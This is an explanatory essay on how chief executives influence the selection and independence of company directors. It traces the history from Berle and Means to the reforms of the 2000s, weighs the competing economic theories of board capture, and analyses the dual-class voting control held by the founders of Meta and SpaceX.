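# Executive influence over the selection and independence of company directors

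## What a board does and how managers came to choose its members

A company's board of directors is legally responsible for overseeing it. The board hires the chief executive, sets their pay and can dismiss them. It also approves major business decisions. Shareholders elect the directors, usually at an annual meeting and with one vote per share. Formally, executives answer to the directors, who answer to the shareholders. In practice, chief executives have often had a say in who joins the board, though outsiders can find it hard to tell how much influence they have had at any one company.

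Most directors of large American companies are now outside directors, meaning they are not employees of the company, and they do the job part-time. Alces, a legal scholar who thinks the board has outlived its purpose, says directors of the largest multinationals typically spend about seventeen hours a month on the job and get almost all their information about the business secondhand. Directors have two jobs, which Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014), in *Co-opted Boards*, call monitoring and advising. These jobs conflict somewhat, because directors need the chief executive's confidence to advise but must be ready to fire the chief executive as monitors.

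### From empty seat to elected director

A seat opens when a director retires, resigns or dies, when the board decides not to renominate a director, or when the board adds one. Directors, the chief executive, a shareholder or a search firm may suggest candidates, and the chief executive often selects the search firm, according to Gordon's history of American boards, *The Rise of Independent Directors in the United States, 1950-2005* (2007). The board's nominating committee vets the candidates and chooses among them. The company then sends shareholders its slate, the list of candidates it proposes for election. Between annual meetings the board can usually fill an empty seat without a shareholder vote, so shareholders may first vote on someone who is already a director.

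A chief executive with no formal role in choosing directors can still have a great deal of influence over the choice. The American Law Institute, a body of lawyers and judges that publishes influential statements of the law, wrote in 1992 that a chief executive would probably be "highly active" in suggesting names to the committee, discussing them with its members and helping to recruit the people chosen. Coles and colleagues assume that chief executives at least approve the slate. Chief executives can also influence who leaves. A director who aggravates the chief executive may, as Gordon puts it, find himself "politely invited not to stand for reelection."

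Shareholders almost always elect the company's slate. In an ordinary election the company nominates one candidate for each seat, and they run unopposed. A shareholder who dislikes a nominee can withhold support but has no one else to vote for. Someone who wants to offer an alternative has to run a proxy contest, a rival campaign to collect proxies, the forms on which shareholders who will not attend the meeting authorize someone else to cast their votes. The challenger must pay for legal compliance, printing, mailing and publicity. The directors in office can use company money for their campaign, while challengers spend their own and, as Gordon describes the rules that emerged in the 1950s, get it back in practice only if they win control of the board.

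Those rules discourage even contests that would benefit shareholders as a whole. Suppose an investor who owns 2% of a company spends $5 million on a campaign, and the new directors raise the company's value by $100 million. The investor's share of the gain is $2 million, so the investor loses $3 million while the other shareholders gain $98 million without paying anything. Running for only one or two seats does not solve the problem, because most of the board will have opposed the campaign and is unlikely to vote to reimburse it. Throughout the period Gordon covers, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of securities markets, also let companies keep rival candidates off their own proxy forms. A large vote for an unopposed slate is therefore weak evidence that shareholders would have picked those people themselves.

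### Berle and Means

The classic account of managers choosing their own overseers is *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), by the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means. Means had published the statistics behind it in *The Separation of Ownership and Control in American Industry* (1931). There he defined control as the actual power to select the board or a majority of it, regardless of how much stock the holder of that power owned, and sorted the 200 largest American railroads, utilities and industrial companies at the end of 1929 by who ultimately had that power.

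| Type of control | What it rested on | Share of companies | Share of their wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management | Stock so scattered that no holder could dominate | 44% | 58% |
| Legal device | Chains of holding companies, non-voting or vote-heavy shares, voting trusts | 21% | 22% |
| Minority | A dominant block below half, usually 20% or more | 23% | 14% |
| Majority | More than half of the stock, but less than about 80% | 5% | 2% |
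| Private | About 80% of the stock or more | 6% | 4% |
| In receivership | Control with a court-appointed receiver | 1% | Negligible |

The Pennsylvania Railroad was the extreme case of scattered stock ownership. Its largest shareholder, an employees' savings association, held 0.34% of the shares, and the twenty largest together held 2.7%. No director or officer was among the twenty.

In such a company, Means argued, a shareholder at election time could abstain, attend and cast a vote too small to matter, or sign the proxy form that the company had mailed out. The form gave the vote to a proxy committee that the existing management had appointed. Management could therefore "virtually dictate their own successors" while owning almost no stock. Means thought the closest parallel was the Catholic Church, in which the pope names the cardinals and the cardinals elect the next pope.

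A fight at the Standard Oil Company of Indiana in 1929 showed how much the proxy machinery mattered. John D. Rockefeller Jr. held 14.5% of the votes and had largely controlled the company for years. When he asked its chairman, Colonel Stewart, to resign, Stewart refused and denied him the use of the company's proxy machinery at the next election. Rockefeller had to write to the shareholders at his own considerable expense, hire eminent lawyers and rely on his public standing. Four days before the vote, both sides claimed a majority. Rockefeller won with 65% of the votes cast, but Means doubted that a man with less money and prestige could have done the same with a 15% stake.

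Berle and Means argued that shareholders should worry because managers who own little of a company can gain by harming it. In the chapter *The Divergence of Interest Between Ownership and Control*, they imagine people who own 60% of a company and make $1 million by selling it overpriced property. As owners they bear $600,000 of the company's loss, so they come out $400,000 ahead. Managers who own a fraction of 1% would keep almost the whole million. The argument assumes that those in control want money above all, and Berle and Means allowed that managers who seek the prestige of running a successful company may want much the same thing as its owners. The law also forbade the crudest self-dealing. A board is supposed to catch the subtler kinds, but it cannot easily do so when the managers are the board and, as Douglas (1934) wrote in the *Harvard Law Review*, "came to be their own supervisors."

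The 44% figure is less reliable than people usually assume. Means had reasonably reliable information on nearly two-thirds of the companies. For some of the rest he relied on newspaper reports and general "street knowledge", and he said that many of his percentages rested on careful guesses. His counting rule is a bigger problem. When a management-controlled corporation held a dominant minority stake in another, he classed the second as ultimately management-controlled too, even though its managers answered to a large shareholder who could hope to remove them. The figure therefore overstates the share of companies whose own managers picked the board, though these facts don't establish by how much.

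Later historians have also found large shareholders at more companies than the 1932 account implied. Cheffins and Bank, who reviewed that work, still regard the separation of ownership from control as the right reference point for large American companies. Another history, *Corporate Governance since the Managerial Capitalism Era*, describes the absence of a dominant shareholder as typical, "if not universal", among these companies since the mid-twentieth century. At any company without a large shareholder, the people who control the proxy form and the treasury have a large advantage in choosing the board. The return of big investors such as pension funds weakened that advantage but did not remove it. Gordon found that these funds mostly avoided full contests, since each would have borne the cost for the benefit of all. From the 1990s they preferred to vote against the company's candidates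 and publicize their reasons, which can embarrass a director but does not elect a replacement.

### From advising to monitoring

In 1950 about half the directors of large American companies were insiders. Gordon estimates that only about 20% were independent in the modern sense. The rest were people such as the company's banker or outside lawyer. He thinks the 20% figure is probably too high, because he had to project a 1970 breakdown back over the earlier years.

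Because people expected the board to advise, there was a reasonable case for letting the chief executive choose its members. A chief executive confides more readily in advisers he trusts than in people whose job is to judge him.

Myles Mace's *Directors: Myth and Reality* (1971) seriously weakened that case. After years of interviewing executives and directors, Mace concluded that boards were not giving much advice either. He found that their counsel "very rarely" reversed a management decision. In a passage Gordon quotes, Mace wrote that managers had learned from experience that directors "will not ask penetrating, discerning, and challenging questions." One chief executive told Mace that he first chose the new director himself, then discussed the choice informally with the three-man committee that officially made the nomination.

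Some of this was still true long after Mace's study. Boivie, Withers and colleagues interviewed 50 directors and executives of American public companies, and most of the directors admitted that they could not monitor executives effectively even if they wanted to, because the chief executive knew so much more than they did. Many did not want to, and said that a board that distrusts its chief executive should find another one. Interviews are soft evidence, but directors have little reason to invent such an admission. Their answers also suggest that weak oversight need not come from directors' loyalty to whoever appointed them.

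Two scandals turned the complaint into a reform program. The Penn Central railroad collapsed in 1970, after its board had approved more than $100 million in dividends over two years while the company was running out of cash. The Watergate investigations then exposed illegal corporate campaign contributions and foreign bribes. Prosecutors or the SEC pursued more than fifty companies, and some 400 others came forward under threat of prosecution. Outside directors generally had not known about the payments, though senior officers often had.

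The law professor Melvin Eisenberg proposed a new theory of the board in *The Structure of the Corporation* (1976). He argued that the board's main task was to monitor executives, which meant judging how well they were doing and replacing them if necessary. This required a different sort of member, and the term "independent director" came into general use in these years for directors with no ties to management that would bias their judgment. The term "corporate governance" also became popular in the 1970s (Cheffins 2012).

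Chief executives accepted the new theory more readily than the loss of control it implied. In 1978 the Business Roundtable, their main association, endorsed the monitoring board and a nominating committee with a majority of outside directors, but was unenthusiastic about letting shareholders put candidates on the company's proxy form. The share of companies with a nominating committee rose from 19% in 1979 to 30% in 1981 in an SEC sample, and was 57% in a different survey in 1989. But that year Jay Lorsch and Elizabeth MacIver reported that 55% of the directors they surveyed said the chief executive was heavily involved in identifying candidates.

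Meanwhile, shareholders were losing one way to elect their own candidates to the board. Cumulative voting lets a shareholder cast all their votes for a single candidate, so about a tenth of the votes is enough to win one seat out of ten. The number of states requiring companies to allow it fell from 22 around 1950 to six by about 1990, after long campaigning by managers.

The collapses of Enron in 2001 and WorldCom in 2002 brought the last changes in this period. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required public companies to have an audit committee of only independent directors and gave that committee, instead of management, the power to hire the auditor. In 2003 the New York Stock Exchange began requiring most of its listed companies to have a nominating committee of only independent directors. That year the SEC also proposed letting shareholders place candidates on the company's proxy form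 in limited circumstances, but the Business Roundtable successfully opposed it.

By 2005 about 75% of directors at large companies were independent. Gordon thinks more than the numbers had changed, since expectations of how directors should behave had shifted along with the rules, but he also calls independence "a state of mind", which no rule can check directly. He says the new nominating committees produce directors who are independent of both the chief executive and the shareholders. The reforms moved the formal choice of new directors from the chief executive to sitting directors, many of whom had reached the board with a chief executive's help. In *Board 3.0*, Gilson and Gordon (2019) still described the members of monitoring boards as part-timers who depend on management for their information. In *Pay without Performance*, Bebchuk and Fried (2004) argued that executives use their influence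 over directors to obtain more pay than they would get through hard bargaining, a view known as managerial power theory.

Influence over a board can enter at several points along this path. Someone judging a particular company can check them in this order:

1. Decide what would count as undue influence, given that some consultation with the chief executive is normal.
2. Find out who holds the votes.
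3. Check whether the board appoints its own successors.
4. Trace who proposed each director and who approved the choice.
5. Count the directors who joined after the chief executive took office.
6. Test each director's ties to management.
7. Look for executives who sit on each other's boards.
8. See what happens to directors who object.
9. Check whether shareholders could replace the directors if they wanted to.

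## Decide what would count as undue influence

Chief executives normally have some say in who joins the board, so evidence of that influence at a company does little to show that it is undue. An assessor has to decide how much influence is too much, which depends on why the board is friendly to the chief executive. The chief executive may have packed the board in order to earn more. Directors may instead have conceded a friendly board in bargaining with a successful chief executive they were afraid of losing. Or shareholders may do better with directors whom the chief executive trusts. Researchers have developed all three explanations in some detail, but their predictions overlap, which makes it harder to tell which one applies.

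### Managerial power theory

Most financial economists have studied executive pay through optimal contracting, the view that boards design pay to give executives the incentives that best serve shareholders, after accounting for the cost of those incentives. *Executive Compensation as an Agency Problem* (Bebchuk and Fried, 2003) builds on the pair's longer 2002 work with David Walker. Bebchuk and Fried object that if executives don't automatically look after shareholders, there is no reason to assume that directors do.

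Directors generally want to keep their seats. The 200 largest American corporations paid their directors an average of $152,626 in 2001, and a seat also brings prestige and business contacts. The company's slate nearly always wins, so a director keeps the seat by staying on the slate, and the chief executive influences who is on it. A director who fights over the chief executive's pay therefore risks losing the seat, and a reputation for haggling makes other companies less likely to offer one. The director would also gain very little from winning, since most directors own only a trivial amount of the company's stock.

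Bebchuk and Fried argue that the same concerns apply when the board hires an outsider, even though the outsider has no hold over the directors yet. The directors know the candidate will soon have a say in their renomination. Generous terms cost them almost nothing personally, while a breakdown in the talks would embarrass them and force them to restart the search.

Outrage, as Bebchuk and Fried call it, stops executives from taking everything. If outsiders think a pay package is indefensible, directors are embarrassed and shareholders become more willing to back a rival slate or a takeover. There is some evidence that this matters. Chief executives whose pay attracted bad press in 1992–94 got relatively small raises afterwards. In companies where shareholders proposed resolutions criticizing executive pay, the chief executive's annual pay fell by an average of $2.7 million over the next two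 years. Some of that fall would probably have happened anyway, because shareholders tend to complain after a year of unusually high pay.

Outrage depends on what outsiders can see, so executives have a reason to hide or disguise their pay. Bebchuk and Fried call this camouflage. Their examples include generous pensions, consulting contracts for retired chief executives who do little consulting, and company loans at below-market interest rates. Under the disclosure rules of the time, the growing value of an executive's pension did not appear in the main table of executive pay.

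The theory predicts higher pay, or pay that depends less on results, wherever executives have more power over the board. Bebchuk and Fried collected a good deal of evidence for this:

- Chief executives who also chaired the board earned 20–40% more.
- Where the largest outside shareholder's stake was twice as big, pay other than salary was 12–14% lower.
- Companies with no outside shareholder above 5% gave their chief executives more pay for luck, such as profits that came from a change in the oil price.
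- Among 129 companies that adopted takeover defenses between 1979 and 1987, chief executives already earned more than the market rate, and the gap then widened.

Pay was also higher where the chief executive had appointed more of the outside directors. Later research on co-option examined this pattern more closely.

### The replies to it

Core, Guay and Thomas (2005), in *Is U.S. CEO Compensation Inefficient Pay Without Performance?*, accept that more powerful chief executives get paid more, but deny that this shows any harm to shareholders.

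Core and colleagues object mainly to the benchmark. Bebchuk and Fried compare actual pay with what a fully independent and well-informed board would agree to in arm's-length bargaining, where the parties have no ties to each other. No real company has such a board, and creating one might cost more than it saved. Replacing every director every year, for instance, would make it very hard for a chief executive to build influence, but it would presumably also leave the board knowing very little about the business. Core and colleagues call a contract optimal if it leaves shareholders with the most value after all such costs. A board that is good at choosing investments may be somewhat lenient on pay and still be the best board available.

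They also argue that shareholders can anticipate this power, because successful chief executives are known to gain influence over time. If a company expects its new chief executive to use that influence to take an extra $10 million eventually, it can offer $10 million less at the start. The chief executive would then have real power but would not be overpaid across the whole period. This works only if somebody bargains hard on the day of hiring, and Bebchuk and Fried's point about outside candidates gives some reason to doubt that anybody does.

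Core and colleagues have a stronger case on incentives. A chief executive's annual pay may barely change with results while their wealth changes a lot. In 2003 the median chief executive in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, held about $30 million in the company's stock and options. A 20% fall in the share price would have cost that person about $8.6 million, more than a year's pay. Gordon (2005), in *Executive Compensation*, finds the argument intriguing but a little circular, because the more stock a company grants this year, the more cash it can justify next year as compensation for the risk of holding it.

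Gordon thinks the timing of the rise in pay may be the strongest evidence against the theory that executives' power over the board explains high pay. Pay rose steeply in the 1990s, when that power was apparently shrinking because boards were becoming more independent and more willing to fire people. A study of the world's 2,500 largest companies found that boards dismissed about 25 chief executives for poor performance in 1995 and about 80 in 2000. The economist Kevin Murphy had already made much the same argument, which Bebchuk and Fried answered in 2003. They doubted that power had declined, because takeover defenses had grown stronger. They also thought that, regardless of any change in power, executives had exploited investors' enthusiasm for stock options and a booming market that made large raises easy to justify and shareholders slow to complain.

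That answer saves the theory, but it also makes the trend in pay weak evidence for or against it. *The Role of Boards of Directors in Corporate Governance* (Adams, Hermalin and Weisbach, 2008) summarizes a different explanation for the same trend, proposed by Hermalin. He argues that tougher boards make the chief executive's job harder and less secure, so candidates demand more money. High pay could therefore be a sign of a strict board.

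Gordon also questions whether camouflage proves undue influence. Harvard University paid two investment managers about $35 million each for 2003 under a strict performance formula, yet the amount infuriated some alumni. A board might hide a sensible package because it fears public anger, without meaning to deceive shareholders.

*CEO Pay Redux*, an article in the *Texas Law Review*, challenges the evidence more directly. It found no significant link between adopting takeover defenses and the level or form of pay, which conflicts with the older study of 129 companies. Pay was higher where companies competed harder for managers, and companies that paid more were also worth more. The last finding is hard to interpret, because a company's success may raise pay rather than result from it. To get around this, the article uses a 2005 accounting rule that pushed companies away from stock options.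 Companies that replaced more of their options with restricted stock (shares that executives cannot sell immediately) gained more value. This is reasonable evidence that boards had been using too many options, but it doesn't show whether chief executives had persuaded them to.

Bebchuk and Fried have the stronger case that power affects pay, but their critics are right that this does not prove American pay as a whole is inefficient. Someone judging a single company can leave open whether the whole system is inefficient. Core and colleagues say the dispute is over whether the problem is limited to a few companies or is widespread. They suggest identifying problem companies by looking for unexplained high pay combined with weak oversight and followed by poor results. Core, Robert Holthausen and David Larcker found this pattern among American companies of the 1980s.

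### Bargaining with a successful chief executive

Hermalin and Weisbach started from a different puzzle, which was why directors who want to oversee the chief executive would ever agree to colleagues who will do it less. They modeled this in *Endogenously Chosen Boards of Directors and Their Monitoring of the CEO* (1998).

1. The company does well or badly for a time under its current chief executive.
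2. The directors revise their estimate of the chief executive's ability.
3. They either hire a replacement or keep the chief executive and bargain over salary and board seats.
4. The resulting board decides whether to go to the trouble of learning more about the chief executive's ability.
5. If what it learns is bad enough, it replaces the chief executive.
6. The company earns its final profits, which are higher on average under an abler chief executive.

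Independence here means the directors' willingness to investigate at step 4, not whether they pass a stock exchange's test. The chief executive wants directors who are less willing to investigate, because the information they find can only increase the risk of dismissal, and the job carries benefits, such as status, that no contract can replace. A chief executive with excellent results is hard to replace and can bargain for more salary, a less independent board or both, while one with poor results has no bargaining power.

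The directors give up some board independence before they agree to extra salary because a small loss of independence matters little to them. Each board begins with the level of independence that its members think is right, *k\**. A small move to a lower level *k* leaves the directors only slightly worse off, by roughly *c*(*k\** − *k*)², where *c* is a constant, whereas each dollar of extra salary costs a full dollar, however small the raise.

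Suppose that one step toward a friendlier board costs the directors the equivalent of $10,000, two steps cost $40,000 in total and three cost $90,000, while the chief executive values each step at $50,000. A chief executive strong enough to win a concession worth $100,000 could take it as salary, which costs the directors $100,000, or as two steps, which cost them $40,000. The directors will offer the two steps. A fourth step would cost them another $70,000, so they would rather pay the chief executive $50,000 in salary instead. The model therefore predicts that the board will become friendlier after the chief executive succeeds, but not necessarily captive.

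Some relaxation of monitoring also makes sense for shareholders. Hermalin and Weisbach (2017) point out in *Assessing Managerial Ability* that watching someone with a strong record is worth less, because the board is unlikely to learn anything that would change its mind. If a company earns $100 million under an able chief executive and $40 million under a poor one, and half of all candidates are able, it would earn $70 million on average under a replacement. If the directors know nothing about their current chief executive, a perfectly reliable investigation raises expected profit by $15 million, from $70 million to $85 million, because they can keep an able one and replace a poor one. If good results have already made them 90% sure that the chief executive is able, the same investigation raises expected profit by only $3 million, from $94 million to $97 million.

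A chief executive who was right for the company in one decade may not be in the next, although in the usual models of this kind, ability never changes. The directors who relaxed during the good years will have to notice the change. So an assessor should care more about whether the board can become strict again than about whether it became friendlier after success.

The evidence for the model is decent but does not distinguish it well from managerial power theory. Adams and colleagues cite a study by Audra Boone and others in which boards were less independent where the chief executive had served longer or owned more stock. They interpret this as a sign of bargaining power, but long service and a large stake would also help a chief executive who wanted to be overpaid. Malcolm Baker and Paul Gompers found no significant link between board independence and the chief executive's length of service.

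Celentano (2020), in *How do Independent Boards Affect Shareholder Value?*, fitted a bargaining model of this kind to data and found that the chief executive's pay captured most of the surplus. If so, chief executives don't seem to accept a friendly board instead of money. But the estimate assumes that the bargaining model is broadly right, so it can't be used to judge whether a rival theory would fit better.

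### Boards that learn more by monitoring less

*A Theory of Friendly Boards* (2007), by Renée Adams and Daniel Ferreira, gives shareholders a reason to want a friendly board from the start. Directors both advise and monitor the chief executive, and they depend on the chief executive for information. Sharing it brings better advice but also makes it easier for the board to interfere. A chief executive facing a strict board may therefore withhold information, and the board then does both jobs badly.

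As a simplified example, suppose good advice is worth $20 million to shareholders and $4 million to the chief executive. An informed board might also overrule the chief executive's favorite project, which would gain shareholders $30 million and cost the chief executive the equivalent of $10 million. The chief executive will then share information only if the chance of being overruled is below 40%.

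| Chance that an informed board overrules | Does the chief executive share information? | Expected gain to shareholders |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Yes | $23 million |
| 30% | Yes | $29 million |
| 60% | No | Nothing |

In this example, shareholders want the strictest board that the chief executive will still talk to. If directors could get the same information from auditors, staff or customers, the 60% board would be worth $38 million and the argument for a friendlier board would disappear. That argument is therefore most convincing for businesses that outsiders find hard to understand. A chief executive who makes this argument while restricting directors' access to staff deserves some suspicion.

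The model fits what directors told Boivie and colleagues about how much more the chief executive knew than they did. The model is harder to confirm at a particular company, because outsiders rarely see what a chief executive tells the board in private.

Friendly boards might also encourage chief executives to work hard. In a model by Andres Almazan and Javier Suarez, which Adams and colleagues describe, a board that can fire the chief executive at will can use that threat to cut the executive's pay after the hard work is done. A chief executive who expects this has less reason to do the work. Shareholders can use a weaker board to promise that this won't happen.

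Directors can also be too aggressive. *Biased Boards* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024) models shareholders' choice between friendly and aggressive directors. Its examples of aggressive directors include former regulators and academics who may care mostly about their own reputations. It mentions OpenAI's removal of its chief executive, which the company quickly reversed, as an extreme case of an antagonistic relationship. Independence from the chief executive evidently doesn't guarantee that a director will serve shareholders. Bebchuk and Fried agree, but conclude that directors should depend more on shareholders.

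### A working standard

Influence can reasonably be called undue when it leaves shareholders worse off than they would be under another board the company could realistically have had. This standard compares the board with a feasible alternative rather than an ideal one, and it doesn't assume that an existing arrangement is justified because it has survived. Adams and colleagues come close to that assumption when they argue that competition should weed out arrangements with known defects, although they concede that the fittest arrangement need not be the best. Competition can be slow, and the people who could fix a captive board often benefit from it.

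Nobody can observe the alternative board, so an assessor has to rely on signs that are more likely under one explanation than another. The first three observations below are common and fit every explanation reasonably well, so they should carry little weight by themselves.

| Observation | Managerial power | Bargaining | Friendly board |
|---|---|---|---|
| The board gets friendlier after good results | Fits, since success adds influence and quiets critics | Predicted | Fits if advice now matters more than monitoring |
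| Long-serving chief executives have friendlier boards | Fits | Predicted, since those who last have usually proved able | Fits if the company relies on their knowledge |
| Pay is high | Predicted | Fits | Fits, but not predicted |
| The board gets friendlier after poor results | Fits | Counts against | Counts against, unless the company newly needs advice |
| The board was friendly before the chief executive had a record | Fits if the chief executive had other power, such as a large stake | Counts against | Predicted where outsiders struggle to understand the business |
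| Unexplained high pay precedes poor results, repeatedly | Predicted | Counts against | Counts against |
| Pay moves into forms that shareholders cannot easily see | Predicted, though fear of the public is another possible cause | Not predicted | Not predicted |
| Pay falls after bad publicity, with no change in results | Predicted | Not predicted | Not predicted |
| The chief executive brings directors bad news early and acts on their advice | Not predicted | Not predicted | Predicted |

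## Find out who holds the votes

An executive who holds most of the votes can elect the entire board, whatever procedure the company uses to choose candidates. The first thing to check is therefore whether anyone else could decide an election. At most large American companies, the executives have the advantage of using the company's proxy form and money, but they could still lose. At Meta and SpaceX, the founder runs the company and can outvote everyone else combined.

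### How extra votes add up

Founders usually keep this power through dual-class shares, which are two or more kinds of share in one company that carry different numbers of votes. In a common arrangement, the public buys Class A shares with one vote each and the founder keeps Class B shares with ten. Suppose the founder owns a fraction *x* of all the company's shares, all of them Class B, and everyone else owns Class A. The founder then has a majority when

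10*x* > 1 − *x*

which means that *x* must be more than 1/11, or just over 9.1% of the shares. A founder with 20% of the shares would have 71% of the votes. With twenty votes a share instead of ten, a stake of 4.8% would be enough for a majority.

The founder needs more than 9.1% if other people also own Class B shares. If two co-founders each own 8% of the company in Class B shares, each has 33% of the votes, and they control the company only if they vote together. Class B shares normally turn into Class A shares when their owner sells them, so if one co-founder sells all their shares to the public, the other's share of the votes rises to 47%.

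Conversion on sale also limits how much a founder can sell without losing control. The founder with 20% can sell more than half of that stake, but loses the majority of the votes when it falls to 9.1%.

A sunset clause in the company's charter ends the extra votes when a set trigger occurs, such as a date, the founder's death or departure, or a fall in the founder's stake below a certain size. A founder with 15% of the shares would drop from 64% of the votes to 15% on the day the Class B shares converted. The founder can avoid a trigger that depends on selling or resigning, but can't stop a date from arriving. Some charters let shareholders vote to postpone the date, so it matters a great deal whether Class B shares get ten votes each in that vote.

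### Which listing rules fall away

Nasdaq and the New York Stock Exchange both define a controlled company as one in which a person, a group or another company holds more than half of the votes for directors. Such a company may go without:

- a majority of independent directors on the board
- a nominating committee with only independent directors
- a compensation committee with only independent directors.

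A company that uses the exemptions still needs an audit committee of independent directors, and its independent directors must meet regularly without management. It must also disclose that it uses the exemptions and explain why it qualifies.

Nasdaq justifies the exemptions by the right of majority shareholders to choose directors. That makes sense for a subsidiary whose parent company owns most of the shares and can watch the managers itself. It is less convincing when a manager controls the vote, and even less so when that manager owns only a small part of the company.

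### Meta

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has been publicly traded since 2012. Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026), the document it sent shareholders before its annual meeting, lists 2,196 million Class A shares with one vote each and 342.4 million Class B shares with ten votes each as of April 1, 2026. It also lists the shares controlled by Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder, chairman and chief executive, which were 341.8 million of the Class B and 0.6 million of the Class A. He therefore had about 3,419 million of the 5,620 million votes, or 60.8%, though he controlled only 13.5% of the shares.

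Zuckerberg could sell about 111 million shares, almost a third of his holding, before his share of the votes fell to 50%, assuming the shares he sold converted to Class A. He would then own 9.1% of the company. If he sold nothing, Meta would have to issue about 1.2 billion new Class A shares to bring his votes down to 50%, nearly half as many shares as it has now.

If Zuckerberg lost his majority of the votes, the directors his votes had elected could still hold most of the seats on Meta's board for some time. Once the Class B shares carry less than half of the votes, the board automatically becomes staggered, with directors serving three-year terms and only a third of them facing election each year. The sitting directors would assign themselves to those terms, and they alone could fill vacancies.

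Meta doesn't use the controlled-company exemptions. Its board classes eleven of its twelve nominees as independent and can nominate only people whom its committee of independent directors has recommended. Meta's executives serve at the board's discretion, so the directors could dismiss Zuckerberg as chief executive. But he could then replace them, no later than the next annual meeting, with people who would rehire him.

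Other shareholders can vote in protest but cannot change the result. Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) lists only the total votes at the May 2026 meeting. If Zuckerberg followed the board's recommendations, subtracting his votes gives a reasonable estimate of how everyone else voted. By this estimate, other shareholders withheld about 55% of their votes from the director John Elkann, who won with 83% of the total. Shareholders withheld the most votes from the four directors on the nominating committee, including Elkann. A proposal to give every share one vote won about 85% of the other shareholders' votes but only 26% overall.

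The Illinois State Treasurer proposed that Meta publish vote results by share class, which would make this sort of estimate unnecessary. In a statement posted online by ICCR (2026), a coalition of investors, the Treasurer argued that separate totals would make support easier to evaluate without altering anyone's voting rights. Meta's board called the disclosure unnecessary. The proposal also failed, although about 65% of the other shareholders' votes supported it.

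### SpaceX

SpaceX, the rocket, satellite and AI company that Elon Musk founded and runs, sold shares to the public in June 2026. Its registration took effect on June 11 (SpaceX, 2026). In its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company estimated that after the offering Musk would have about 82% of the votes and own about 46% of the shares.

Musk holds 91.6% of SpaceX's Class B shares, which carry ten votes each, as Meta's do. His control does not depend only on his share of the company's total votes, because Class B shareholders, voting separately, elect 51% of the directors, rounded up, which is five out of eight. Only a majority of the Class B votes can remove Musk as a director, chairman or chief executive.

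These class rights would matter most if Musk sold much of his stake. Other people own about 477 million Class B shares. If they kept them, Musk could control the class by holding slightly more than that number, or about 3.6% of all SpaceX's shares. If he sold his Class A shares first, he would lose his majority of the combined votes when his stake fell to about 12% of all shares. Between 12% and 3.6%, he would still choose five of the eight directors, and nobody could dismiss him without his consent.

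The filing gives no end date for the extra votes. Class B shares convert when their owner sells them, but not when they pass to family members or certain trusts, so Musk's family could inherit control. SpaceX can also issue new Class B shares to Musk, his family and permitted entities.

For now, a sunset would change less at SpaceX than at Meta. With one vote per share and no class rights, Musk would have about 46% of the votes. Shareholders rarely all vote. About 80% of Meta's Class A shares were present or represented at its 2026 meeting. If the same proportion of SpaceX's other shares voted, Musk would still have about 52% of the votes cast.

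SpaceX uses the controlled-company exemptions. Its board classes five of the eight directors as independent, so it would currently satisfy the ordinary majority rule, but it doesn't have to keep doing so. Its combined compensation and nominating committee includes Antonio Gracias, whom the board doesn't class as independent. Both initial members of the audit committee are independent, and SpaceX has a year to find a third.

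| | Meta | SpaceX |
|---|---|---|
| Founder's share of all shares | 13.5% | About 46% |
| Founder's share of all votes | 60.8% | About 82% |
| Who elects the directors | All voting shares together | Class B elects five of eight; all voting shares elect the rest |
| Controlled-company exemptions | Available but not used | Used for the compensation and nominating committee |
| Who can remove the chief executive | The board | A majority of the Class B votes |

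Gujarat Samachar's *SpaceX IPO filing says only Elon Musk can remove Elon Musk* reports that governance experts thought SpaceX's removal clause went further than usual, because boards normally keep the formal power to dismiss a founder, even one who holds most of the votes. Officials who oversee large investment funds wrote in a letter that Fortune (2026) quotes that, "as a mathematical matter", Musk can lose his job only if he votes against himself.

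In practice, the two companies may differ mostly in timing. Meta's directors could dismiss Zuckerberg and explain their reasons publicly before he replaced them. That could matter in an emergency, such as the discovery of fraud. SpaceX's directors could publicize their concerns or resign, but Musk would remain in charge.

### The case for founder control and the objections

Meta's board argues that the share structure lets it and the managers focus on the long term, and that various studies have found no harm to company performance. The argument is most plausible for a young company with an unusual plan, which the founder may understand much better than investors do. If all shares had equal votes, shareholders might replace the founder or sell the company before the plan had time to work. Investors also know about the unequal votes when they buy, and those who dislike the arrangement can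 pay less for the shares.

This case tends to weaken as a company gets older. The founder's original insight may matter less, and the business may need skills the founder doesn't have. Founders also tend to sell shares over time, which gives them less reason to avoid harming the company. In Berle and Means's example of a $1 million gain at the company's expense, Musk would bear about $460,000 of the loss through his stake in SpaceX, and Zuckerberg about $135,000 through his stake in Meta. A founder who had sold down to the 9.1% threshold would bear only $91,000 and still keep control.

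Research on share prices broadly supports the idea that founder control loses value with age. In *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation*, Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste compared dual-class companies with similar single-class ones. The dual-class companies were worth more on average when they first listed, but this advantage faded over the following years. The extra votes may not have caused the decline, because founders who can insist on them may have unusually promising companies to begin with, and early promise tends to fade anyway. The finding is also an average, so it doesn't show whether Zuckerberg's control is still good for Meta's other shareholders. But it is a reasonable argument for making founders justify their extra votes again after some years, as a sunset would.

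Many large investors want extra votes to expire after a set time, or not to exist at all. In a June 2026 letter to SpaceX, the Council of Institutional Investors (2026), which represents pension funds and other large shareholders, asked for a single class of shares or at least a time-based sunset. The proposal for equal votes at Meta suggested a seven-year phase-out. The comptrollers of New York City and New York State and CalPERS, California's public employee pension fund, also asked SpaceX for a majority-independent board and an end to Musk's protection from removal, according to Epstein's *Public Company, Private Control*. Their basic argument is that people who supply most of a company's capital should be able to replace those who run it badly. This argument fits Meta better than SpaceX, where Musk owns nearly half of the shares.

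The founder's defenders can reply, much as Core and colleagues did about pay, that these investors knew what they were buying, and a lower price at listing does compensate the first buyers. But it gives the founder little reason to behave well twenty years later, and index funds have to buy whatever is in the index they follow. The law professor Dorothy Lund said in Axios' *Musk declares himself CEO for life* (2026) that SpaceX's provisions would "essentially eliminate investor input" for as long as the company lasts.

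Shareholders who cannot outvote a founder can sometimes sue on the company's behalf, but SpaceX has restricted that too. Its bylaws require a shareholder or group to own 3% of the company before bringing such a suit. At the expected offering price, that stake was worth about $53 billion.

### How control changes the later checks

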